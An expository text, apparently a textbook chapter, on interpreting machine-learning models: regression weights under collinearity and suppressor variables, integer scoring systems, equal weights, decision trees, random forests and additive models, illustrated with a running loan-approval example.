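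Exact copies are rare, but near-copies cause much the same trouble. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, work through the case of two features. If both features and the outcome are on a standard scale, ordinary regression gives the weights

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two features, and R₁ and R₂ are their correlations with the outcome. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Take R₁ = 0.60 and R₂ = 0.55, so that both features go up with the outcome and are almost equally good predictors of it. If r is 0.5, the weights are 0.43 and 0.33, which is what most people would expect. At r = 0.95 they are 0.79 and −0.21, and at r = 0.99 they are 2.79 and −2.21.

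The second weight turns negative once r exceeds R₂/R₁, here about 0.92. If one feature is a much weaker predictor than the other, a small overlap is enough to reverse the sign of its weight. Analysts usually check for overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − q), where q is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can explain. They often treat values above 10 as a sign of severe overlap. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a pair of predictors that met the condition for a reversed sign with a factor of only 1.10, so the standard check would not have flagged them.

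Sharma and colleagues also fitted a linear model that uses 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature below which it conducts electricity without resistance. With samples of 810 materials, many weights varied between resamples by at least their average size. With 16,200 materials, the weights stabilized, and the model explained 73.5% of the variation among materials it hadn't been trained on. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which measure nearly the same thing, still had weights of opposite sign. An average of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights, and its variance inflation factor was about 10,000.

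More data therefore makes the weights repeatable but not easy to read. The opposite signs may even be correct. A mean exceeds a geometric mean by more when the numbers are more spread out, so a model that subtracts one from the other may in effect be using the differences in mass between a compound's atoms. Anyone who read either weight alone as the effect of heavy atoms would miss this.

Leaving out a feature can also reverse the sign of a weight. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, whose association may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age. Suppose 80% of 1,000 old people and 10% of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 4% to 2% for the young. Then 9.1% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 6.9% of unvaccinated people. The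 weight on vaccination would therefore be positive in a model without age and negative in a model that includes it.

### Remedies for overlap

The simplest remedy is to group overlapping features and report the sum of their weights. In the example with r = 0.95, the sum is 0.59. Ridge regression does some of this automatically because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 but 13 for weights of 3 and −2. A ridge penalty of 0.1, on the scale that Sharma and colleagues use, changes the weights in the example from 0.79 and −0.21 to 0.45 and 0.11. This reduces their sum only to 0.56 and the share of variation explained only from 36% to 35%.

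The second feature's sign depends on a setting that hardly affects accuracy. Sharma and colleagues saw the same thing in real data and concluded that there is no fundamental reason to choose one penalty over another for interpreting the weights. The sum is more reliable, but someone has to decide which features belong together and put them on a common scale. An applicant also can't use the sum to decide which of two debts to pay off first.

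Sign constraints use outside knowledge to limit the weights. If experts know that a feature raises the risk, the bank can require its weight to be zero or more, an option that *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) includes. This rules out 3 and −2 for the two copies of one feature, but still allows 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0 and 1. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* used non-negative weights to relate features of 96 images to brain activity, and reports that overlap between the features still made the weights less stable.

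### Large weights on irrelevant features

A feature can have a large weight even if it is unrelated to the outcome. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two sensors recording brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best linear model recovers the signal perfectly by subtracting the second reading from the first, which gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. A surgeon who concluded from the equally large weights that the signal was present at both sensors could cut in the wrong place.

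Statisticians call the second reading a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. For illustration, suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease adds 20. A pressure of 135 is then normal for a 70-year-old and a sign of disease in a 30-year-old. A good model subtracts half the age from the pressure, so age has a weight of −0.5 even though the disease is equally common at all ages. A reader could easily mistake that negative weight for evidence that young people are more at risk.

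*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the weight a linear model gives a suppressor. One feature contains the signal plus noise, and the other, the suppressor, contains only noise. The best model gives the suppressor a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ times the other feature's weight, where c is the correlation between the noises and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the first feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the other feature's weight, with the opposite sign.

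Part of this is due to units. In a second example from the neuroimaging paper, an uninformative sensor has twice the weight of an informative one. The informative sensor's readings alone have a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome, the uninformative sensor's 0.04, and the best combination of the two 0.92. But the uninformative sensor's readings also vary much less, and after rescaling to correct for this, its weight is only about 43% of the other's. In two-feature examples of this kind, rescaling always makes the uninformative feature's weight the smaller of the two. The weight still isn't zero, though, so a reader would still think the sensor had picked up some of the signal.

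Penalties on the weights don't solve the problem either. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from 64 sensors, in which they knew how strongly each sensor picked up the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with these strengths. An L1 penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 and a ridge penalty raised it to 0.76.

Their remedy is to calculate how each feature varies with the model's output. They call the result an activation pattern. In the blood pressure example, the model outputs how far a patient's pressure is above normal for their age. This doesn't rise or fall with age, so age gets a value of zero. In the simulations, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the truth. The covariance between each sensor and the outcome, which requires no model, did equally well. A bank can therefore learn a good deal just by comparing the debt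 ratios of borrowers who defaulted with those of borrowers who repaid.

Activation patterns can't replace the weights, though, because nobody can calculate a score from them. They also describe each feature separately, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features can carry information together that none of them carries alone. Age is such a feature in the blood pressure example. Its pattern is zero, but dropping it would make the diagnoses worse.

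### What the model computes and what is true of the world

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes too far in arguing that suppressors refute the widely held view, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. The weight of −0.5 on age describes the calculation exactly, so if a clerk types 60 instead of 50, the score will be 5 points too low. Someone checking a calculation or looking for a typing error needs nothing more. But the weight doesn't show whether the disease is more common among the young. To learn that, a reader has to know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in the data.

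A weight gives the effect of changing one input while the rest stay fixed, but in practice several inputs usually change together. When a patient ages ten years, their normal blood pressure typically rises by 5 points as well, and the two effects on the score cancel out. The same can happen to the loan applicant with a debt ratio of 40%, two years in the job and a score of 5. If they move to a job that pays a third more, their debt ratio falls to 30%, which lowers the score by 1. But their years in the job also go back to zero, which raises it by 1, so the score stays at 5 and the bank refuses them again.

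Even a change that improves the score may leave the outcome unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* compares this to treating a symptom of a genetic condition, which can change a model's output without affecting the condition. The paper also discusses a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. For example, if a written test underrates one group by 10 points, a model can correct this by adding 10 points to that group's scores. An auditor can't tell from the weight alone which is happening, and if the weight is a correction, deleting the attribute would bring back the test's bias.

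Haufe and his co-authors conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. They accept that a sparse model at least leaves fewer features to investigate. This helps an auditor, who can question the role of every feature in a model with five features but hardly in one with five hundred.

### Scoring systems with small whole numbers

Many doctors use linear models that they can add up in their heads. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure scores 2. The bank's formula can also be made easier to calculate, without changing any decisions, by writing it as "debt ratio minus five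 times the years in the job", with a refusal above 20.

*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) describes how people usually make such scores. A panel of physicians agreed on the points for CHADS₂. For SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, researchers fitted a logistic regression, multiplied the weights by 10 and rounded them. Rounding can make a score worse by removing features with small weights. A weight of 0.04, for example, becomes 0.4 and then 0. If ten features have weights of that size, the score loses all ten.

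Ustun and Rudin's method, SLIM, searches for the best whole numbers directly. It minimises

share of past cases misclassified + C₀ × number of features used

with each weight restricted to a set such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. (A third, tiny term makes the method prefer weights of 1 and 1 to the equivalent 2 and 2.) C₀ has a plain meaning, which is the most accuracy that the method will give up in order to remove a feature. If it is 0.01, a feature has to improve accuracy on past cases by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Users can also set a maximum rate of false alarms, or allow one feature only if another is present. They can't do this reliably by rounding, because rounding may break the limits afterwards. The price is a much harder computation than ordinary regression.

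A later version, RiskSLIM, uses logistic regression, so it gives probabilities as well as decisions. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) adds a limit on the number of questions the user must answer. There can be fewer questions than weights, because one question about age may lead to several age bands, each with its own weight. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) allows for nonlinear effects. Its classification scores needed 60% fewer rules on average than those of AutoScore, an established method, with competitive accuracy.

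Whole numbers make a score easier to calculate, but they don't change what a weight means. Points for overlapping features still depend on which other features are in the score, and a suppressor can have points like any other feature. Dividing a feature such as age into bands also makes the score jump at the cutoffs. A patient gains a CHADS₂ point on their 75th birthday, though their risk has hardly changed since the day before. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that whole-number weights alone don't make a score fit for use in a clinic.

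### Dawes's equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked whether the weights need fitting at all. He compared models with fitted weights to models in which experts choose the features and their signs, and every feature has the same weight. The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes for three tasks. The random weights in the table had the right signs but arbitrary sizes, and the fitted weights were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

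| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Predicting the grades of 90 students from 10 features | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting faculty ratings of 111 students from 3 features | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights twice. The samples of students are small, and the judges' figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But the pattern fits Dawes's explanation that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per feature to reliably beat equal ones. The study of patients had 78 cases per feature and the study of grades had nine. A bank with 2,000 past loans and 20 features should probably fit its weights, while one with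 100 loans of a new type might do better with equal weights.

Dawes also cites a study in which 43 loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time on average. Using the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

Equal weights work because predictions change little when the weights move away from their best values. If X and Y are two unrelated features on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the first gives more weight to Y and the second gives more weight to X. If such different weights rank people in much the same order, the exact size of a fitted weight is weak evidence of how much its feature matters.

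The method depends heavily on experts to pick relevant features, know the direction of each effect and put everything on a common scale. Adding a raw test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5, for example, would make the grades irrelevant. Equal weights also count near-duplicates twice, so a bank that included both the debt ratio and the share of income spent on card payments would in effect double the weight of debt. And an expert would probably leave out a suppressor or give it the wrong sign. With the two brain sensors, adding the readings instead of subtracting one from the other would double the interference from the heartbeat.

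## Reading a decision tree

A decision tree uses only the features on one path to make a prediction for an applicant, while a linear model uses every feature. But a tree has no single number for the effect of the debt ratio, because that effect depends on every question that mentions the ratio and on which applicants reach each question.

### Growing a tree one question at a time

Most tree-growing algorithms choose one question at a time. The best known, CART, tries every feature and every possible cutoff, and keeps the question that best separates the past cases by outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, it usually uses the Gini index to measure how mixed a group is. The index is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that defaulted. It is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if half defaulted.

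Suppose the bank has 100 past loans, and the two most promising cutoffs are a debt ratio of 35% and four years in the job.

| | Under 4 years in job | 4 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio up to 35% | 5 of 25 defaulted | 1 of 35 defaulted |
| Debt ratio above 35% | 22 of 25 defaulted | 2 of 15 defaulted |

With 30 defaults among the 100 loans, the index starts at 0.42. Splitting on the debt ratio gives a group of 60 with an index of 0.18 and a group of 40 with an index of 0.48, for a weighted average of 0.300. Splitting on years in the job gives 0.305, so CART chooses the debt ratio. It then repeats the search inside each group. Among the 40 borrowers with high debt ratios, the four-year cutoff lowers the index from 0.48 to 0.22. Among the other 60, most people repaid on both sides of that cutoff, so the bank can leave them as one leaf. If each leaf predicts the majority outcome of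 its past cases, the result is the bank's three-leaf tree.

A branch stops growing when its group has only one outcome or is too small to divide, and many algorithms then prune branches that contribute little. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Random Forests* that the search for splits favors features with many possible cutoffs, such as exact income. These features have more chances than a yes-or-no feature to produce a good split by luck. Some algorithms reduce this bias by using a statistical test to choose the feature before looking for a cutoff.

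### One path and the whole tree

As Lipton pointed out, the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path through it. Each extra level adds one comparison to the longest path and can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 comparisons and 64 leaves, but following any one applicant through it takes at most six comparisons.

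A regulator who wants to confirm that a higher debt ratio never helps an applicant must check every question about debt in the tree, not just one short path. For each question, they must compare the leaves on its two sides for applicants who are otherwise alike. As a tree gets deeper, its leaves are also based on fewer past loans. If the bank has 2,000 past loans, a tree with 64 leaves has an average of about 31 loans per leaf.

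### Imitating a sloping boundary

Each question in an ordinary tree compares one feature with one cutoff. If the two features are the axes of a chart, every question splits the chart along a horizontal or vertical line. The bank's linear formula has a sloping boundary, because it approves anyone whose debt ratio is at most 20 plus five times their years in the job. A tree can only approximate that slope with a series of horizontal and vertical steps.

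For applicants with up to ten years in the job, a tree could set a separate debt limit for each year: 22.5% in the first, 27.5% in the second, and so on. The tree would need 19 questions, and its limits would still be wrong by up to 2.5 percentage points.

| Steps | Leaves | Questions | Smallest possible depth | Largest error in the debt limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12.5 points |
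| 5 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 5 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 40 | 39 | 6 | 1.25 points |

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves but adds only a level or so to the depth, so predicting a single decision stays easy. But a reader would have to work out from ten separate cutoffs that each extra year in the job raises the debt limit by five points, and a tree grown from real data would probably have uneven steps that hide this rule.

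Oblique trees avoid the staircase by allowing a weighted sum in a question. For example, "Is the debt ratio minus five times the years in the job above 20?" reproduces the bank's linear policy in one split. A split on two features is still easy to draw, but if every question used twenty, each one would be a linear model of its own, with all the problems of reading weights.

### Testing people on trees of animals

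*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested how the size and shape of a tree affect the people using it. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and reptiles, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. The survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, all students, researchers or other specialists in computing. Of these, 52 finished the survey and 17 answered only the classification questions.

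| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find an unusual property in a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

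The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each split and the question depth, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer a question. Question depth mattered most. The classification task included 18 comparisons in which only this depth changed. With greater depth, people took significantly longer to answer in 13 of them and gave higher difficulty ratings in 16. Depth didn't affect whether people classified the animals correctly, presumably because almost everyone did. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the answer wasn't close to the top of the tree.

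When respondents rated whole trees, the number of leaves mattered much more than the depth. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with depth. This fits the difference between following one path and understanding the whole tree, although we can't tell from 11 small trees what happens with 64 leaves. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to large trees.

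Experience made little difference to classification, but data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%. A bank could probably teach its staff to follow a path in a few minutes, but it shouldn't assume that they will then notice what is odd about the tree. Unlike a new loan officer, the respondents also knew the subject already, so they could catch a misread branch because they knew, for example, that frogs are amphibians.

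Presentation mattered about as much as size. When respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred 4 leaves to 10 by an average of 1.9 points, a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.3, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.5. When respondents checked statements, negated statements caused more trouble than extra depth, leaves or branches did. Without changing any decisions, a bank can draw the tree, name its features clearly and avoid negatives. It can also favour trees that settle the most common cases near the top.

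### Tables, trees and lists of rules

The bank's tree can also be a table:

| Debt ratio | Years in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35% | Any | Approve |
| Above 35% | Under 4 | Refuse |
| Above 35% | 4 or more | Approve |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables like this with binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules. People who used the tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and they voted tables the easiest format. The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, so familiarity with other kinds of tables may have helped. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, an earlier paper on the design of the animal survey, reports that larger models in the Huysmans experiment led to slower, less accurate and less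 confident answers.

Alignment may explain much of the tables' success. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) found that people read rules much faster, with no loss of accuracy, when each feature kept its own position across all the rules. In a table, every debt cutoff is in the debt column, while in a tree the cutoffs can be at different heights on different branches. The advantage probably shrinks as features are added, since a full table for ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 rows before merging.

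Trees did better in a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, also from 2011. As Piltaver and colleagues describe it, 50 students compared pairs of models from three tree-growing and three rule-learning algorithms, and found the trees more comprehensible. The students only gave opinions and did not have to use the models to answer questions. The study's evidence on size is less clear than later papers suggest. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as finding that complexity makes models harder to understand, but *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites it among studies in which larger models could be easier to understand.

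Lage and colleagues measured the effect of length using decision sets, collections of independent if-then rules. Any tree can be turned into a decision set with one rule per leaf. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who had passed the practice questions and stayed on task. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In the experiment on length, the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

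Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer, though this was significant in only one of the two settings. Each new intermediate concept added about six seconds. For the bank, a separate line might define "stretched" as having a debt ratio above 35% and under four years in the job. The researchers were surprised that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when they used a named concept. A name may save effort only after people have learned it, as with the chunks that experienced loan officers use.

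None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect that participants therefore took longer on harder tasks rather than making more mistakes. They also excluded more than half of the people they recruited, so the results describe people who could already handle logical rules. A busy loan officer might make more mistakes when given a long list.

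### Conditions that a decision doesn't need

The path through a decision tree can include conditions that had no bearing on the decision, although people usually treat the whole path as the reason for it. Even in the bank's tree, an applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and five years in the job reaches the approval leaf by meeting two conditions, a debt ratio above 35% and at least four years in the job. The tree approves everyone with at least four years in the job, so the debt condition is irrelevant. If the bank explained the approval by copying out the path, it would be telling the applicant that their high debt ratio was part of the reason.

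Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that, for some policies, every decision tree has paths with more conditions than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of ten independent criteria. An applicant who meets none of them has to go through all ten questions, because meeting any one would change the answer. An applicant who meets only the last criterion also goes through all ten, even though that criterion alone is enough for approval. Changing the order of the questions only changes which criterion comes last.

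Redundant conditions are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues found them on 55% to 75% of the paths in published trees that an algorithm had optimised to be small. One path had five conditions when two were enough. In some trees grown on more complex datasets, the redundant features on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

A program can remove redundant conditions from a path by checking each one in turn and dropping it if the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different answer. For the applicant with five years in the job, the only refusal leaf requires less than four years, so the program can drop the debt condition. This takes negligible computing time, even for large trees.

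Izza and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That seems too strong, given how quick the fix is. Redundant conditions don't hinder someone predicting an output, since the full path still leads to the right leaf, but they can mislead in refusal letters and audits, where people read every condition as a reason. One way to spot a redundant condition is to change the value it tests and see whether the decision can change while the other conditions hold.

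### A different tree from nearly the same data

In the bank's 100 loans, the debt ratio beat years in the job by a Gini index of 0.300 to 0.305. Now suppose that a clerk finds a mistake in one record. A borrower with high debts and a long time in the job, whom the bank had recorded as defaulting, had in fact repaid. With that one correction, the debt split scores 0.304 and the job split 0.287, so years in the job becomes the first question:

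- **Four years or more in the job:** approve.
- **Under four years, debt ratio up to 35%:** approve.
- **Under four years, debt ratio above 35%:** refuse.

This tree makes the same decision as the old one for every possible applicant, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the change. But an applicant with a debt ratio of 30% and six years in the job used to get the loan because of low debt and now gets it because of long tenure. The redundant condition has also moved to the path for applicants with low debt and little time in the job.

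In larger trees, the decisions often change as well. A different first question sends different cases down each branch, so every later question is chosen using different data. Splits near the bottom are especially fragile because they rest on few cases. Readers often treat the top question as the most important factor, and in this example a single loan would determine which factor that is.

The bank can check for this by resampling its records, as it can for feature selection. If it grows 100 trees this way and the debt ratio comes first in 60 and years in the job in 40, the order of the two questions means very little. The bank should also compare the trees' decisions on a fixed set of applicants, because trees may ask questions in a different order and still make the same decisions, or look alike but use different cutoffs.

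### The same questions in several places

Trees also grow large when a policy has alternative routes to approval. A bank might approve people who have either low debts and a steady job, or a guarantor and savings. A list of rules can state this in two lines with two conditions each. In a tree, an applicant can fail the first route at either of its two questions, and both failures have to lead to the questions about guarantor and savings. The tree therefore contains that pair of questions twice, and has six questions in total. With three such routes, the tree needs 14 questions. With four, it needs 30, while the list of rules needs only four lines.

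Mues, Baesens and colleagues (*Decision diagrams in machine learning*, 2004) used credit-risk data to study repeated subtrees in decision trees. They warn that this repetition can make a tree too large for the experts who have to validate it. A decision diagram lets separate branches rejoin, so each repeated group of questions needs to appear only once.

Repeated tests in a tree are easy to miss when the copies are far apart, and they make corrections risky. If the bank raises the minimum savings from $5,000 to $8,000 in one copy but forgets the other, two applicants with the same savings and guarantor can get different answers because one failed the debt test and the other failed the employment test.

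### Searching for the best small tree

CART is a greedy algorithm. It takes the best question available at each step and never goes back, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose salaried workers default on seasonal repayment plans and seasonal workers default on monthly plans, while everyone else repays. If the four groups are equally large, splitting on either feature alone leaves a default rate of 50% on both sides. Neither split improves the Gini index, so CART may stop or split on an irrelevant feature, even though the two questions together predict every outcome.

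Optimal methods compare whole trees instead. GOSDT, short for generalized and scalable optimal sparse decision trees, minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ applies to each leaf, much as C₀ applies to each feature in the SLIM scoring systems. The algorithm avoids fitting every possible tree by discarding whole families of trees once it can prove that none will beat the best tree found so far.

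An optimal tree has no leaf that is there just because of an unlucky early split. But the tree is optimal only for the past data, the chosen penalty and the cutoffs that the search considered. Finding the smallest tree is also computationally hard. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, note that optimal methods tend to scale poorly to large datasets and often require someone to divide continuous features into ranges first. SPLIT, a faster and nearly optimal relative of GOSDT, averaged 80.3% accuracy across the 26 datasets in their comparison, against 85.2% for CART, so a better search doesn't always make the tree more accurate.

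Optimality doesn't remove the other problems either. The 55% to 75% of paths that Izza and colleagues found to be redundant were in optimal trees. The two versions of the bank's tree also make the same errors and have three leaves each, so GOSDT's formula gives both the same score.

### Averaging hundreds of trees

A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees on different random samples of the cases, usually considering a random subset of features at each split, and then averages their outputs or takes a vote. Because individual trees are unstable, they make different errors, which tend to cancel out when the trees are combined. This generally makes the predictions more accurate and more stable than those of a single tree.

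With many trees, however, there is no longer one path to follow. With 500 trees of depth 10, a single prediction can take 5,000 comparisons. The 35% debt cutoff becomes hundreds of different cutoffs, each applying to different applicants. A person could still read any one tree, but it contributes only one of the 500 votes that determine the prediction.

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of summarising a forest in a simpler model, using 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets. Some methods pick the tree most similar to the others, some train a new tree on the forest's predictions, and some extract a short list of rules. No method was best at everything. For numerical outcomes, a tree with a separate additive formula in each leaf performed best overall. Such a tree has less need to approximate smooth trends with many small steps. Another method consistently gave the most compact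 summaries.

These summaries are post-hoc explanations, and they can match a forest's predictions while using different features. If two features are near-duplicates, such as debt ratio and card payments, a summary tree might use only card payments even though most of the forest's trees use the debt ratio. A refused applicant would then get a readable reason that doesn't describe the model behind the refusal. Picking a real tree from the forest is also risky, because those trees are often deep and can split on irrelevant features at any level.

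### A curve at each branch

Upadhya and Cohen propose making single trees smaller by allowing more complex questions. Suppose that applicants under 25 and over 70 default more often than everyone else. An ordinary tree needs two questions about age to separate them from the rest, and may then need two copies of the questions that follow. In Upadhya and Cohen's "shape generalized tree", each question can use a curve over one feature, such as age. Applicants go one way if the curve is above zero at their age and the other way otherwise, so both high-risk groups can take the same branch.

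To build a question, the training algorithm first grows a small tree on each feature separately, which divides that feature's values into ranges. It then assigns each range to a branch so that the resulting groups are as unmixed as possible, and picks the feature that produces the least mixed groups. In an invented example with two features, an ordinary tree needed six splits and a depth of four, while the new kind of tree needed two questions and a depth of two. Across the 26 datasets, the new trees averaged 86.3% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for CART, and a version with up to three branches per question reached 87.8%.

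Curves for single features don't solve the staircase problem, because the debt limit in the bank's formula depends on both features. For such cases, Upadhya and Cohen offer a version whose questions can use two features. A reader would see each two-feature question as a coloured map. On two datasets, these trees at depth two did about as well as depth-six oblique trees with two features per question.

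Counting questions makes the new trees look simpler than they are. A question like "Is the debt ratio above 35%?" has one cutoff, but a curve may cross zero five times, and the reader has to find which range contains the applicant's value. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that this may take more effort and call for tests on people, which they haven't yet run. Piltaver and colleagues' results suggest that shorter paths should help, but their trees used only simple questions, so the results can't show how many of those take as much effort to follow as one curve.

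## Handling curved, non-monotonic and interacting effects

Suppose the bank checks how often past borrowers defaulted at five ages, with the same number of borrowers at each. The default rate is 20% at age 20, 8% at 30, 5% at 45, 8% at 60 and 20% at 70. The best straight line through these rates is flat at their average, 12.2%, because the fall before 45 cancels the rise after it. A linear model would therefore give age a weight of zero. Someone reading the weights would conclude that age doesn't matter, although 20-year-olds default four times as often as 45-year-olds.

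The bank could keep the linear model and add the square of age as another feature. The formula 53.6 − 2.16 × age + 0.024 × age² comes close to all five rates. But age and its square always change together, so neither weight can be interpreted by itself. A reader has to combine the two to find the effect of one more year, which is a fall of about 0.7 percentage points at age 30 and a rise of about 0.7 at age 60.

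### A curve in place of a weight

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here b is a constant and each f is the shape function of one feature. For an outcome such as a price, g changes nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually turns the probability into log-odds, as in logistic regression. A linear model is the special case in which every f is a straight line.

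Suppose the bank adds a shape function for age to its loan formula. The function adds 1 point for applicants under 25, subtracts 0.3 for those from 25 to 64, and adds 0.75 from 65 onwards. (Some countries restrict the use of age in lending.) Under the old formula, an applicant with a debt ratio of 30% and two years in the job scored exactly 4, and the bank approved the loan. Under the new one, the bank would refuse the same applicant at age 22, with a score of 5, and approve them at age 40, with a score of 3.7.

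If 15% of applicants are under 25 and 10% are 65 or over, these contributions average zero. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) centre all their curves this way in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A positive value then always means a higher score than average for that feature, and an expert can delete a curve without shifting the average score.

When each feature has its own curve, a given value of a feature still contributes the same amount whatever the other features are, which is the most useful property of a linear model. For example, turning 25 lowers every applicant's score by 1.3. Finding a contribution also takes less arithmetic, since the reader reads it off a graph instead of multiplying. But no single number describes the effect of age. A refused applicant who needs to lower their score by one point can't divide by a weight to find out how much a feature has to change. They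 have to search for a value where the curve is one point lower, and there may be several or none.

Readers also need a new measure of importance. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the curve's average distance from zero over the cases in the data. For age this is 0.15 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.45 points. Like a rescaled weight, this figure depends on the mix of applicants. Curves also share the other weaknesses of weights. Overlapping features can distort them. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) also stresses in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that even a readable curve describes a correlation, not what would happen if someone intervened.

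### Fitting the curves

A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. With enough knots it could pass through nearly every past case, noise included, so the fitting procedure minimises

error on past cases + λ × wiggliness of the curves

where wiggliness is usually the square of the second derivative, added up along each curve. A straight line has no wiggliness, so a very large λ turns the model back into a linear one.

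Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, build each curve from many small decision trees. Training starts with a model that predicts the average for everyone. The computer then grows a small tree on one feature to predict the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to the model. With the five ages, the errors are +7.8 points at age 20 and −1.95 on average at the other ages. A tree that splits only at age 25, scaled to a tenth, would raise the prediction for borrowers under 25 by 0.78 points and lower it for everyone else by about 0.2. The next tree uses the next feature, and the computer cycles through all the features many times. It also repeats the process on resampled data and averages the results.

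A random forest also adds up hundreds of trees, and nobody can read the total. An EBM avoids this because each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees about age add up to one function of age. The bank can draw that function as a graph with steps, so the reader doesn't have to look at the trees.

### The effort of reading a curve

Different fitting methods can produce very different curves for the same feature. In one example from *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), three additive models gave curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks. A kink here is a peak or a trough, so the bank's U-shaped curve for age has one.

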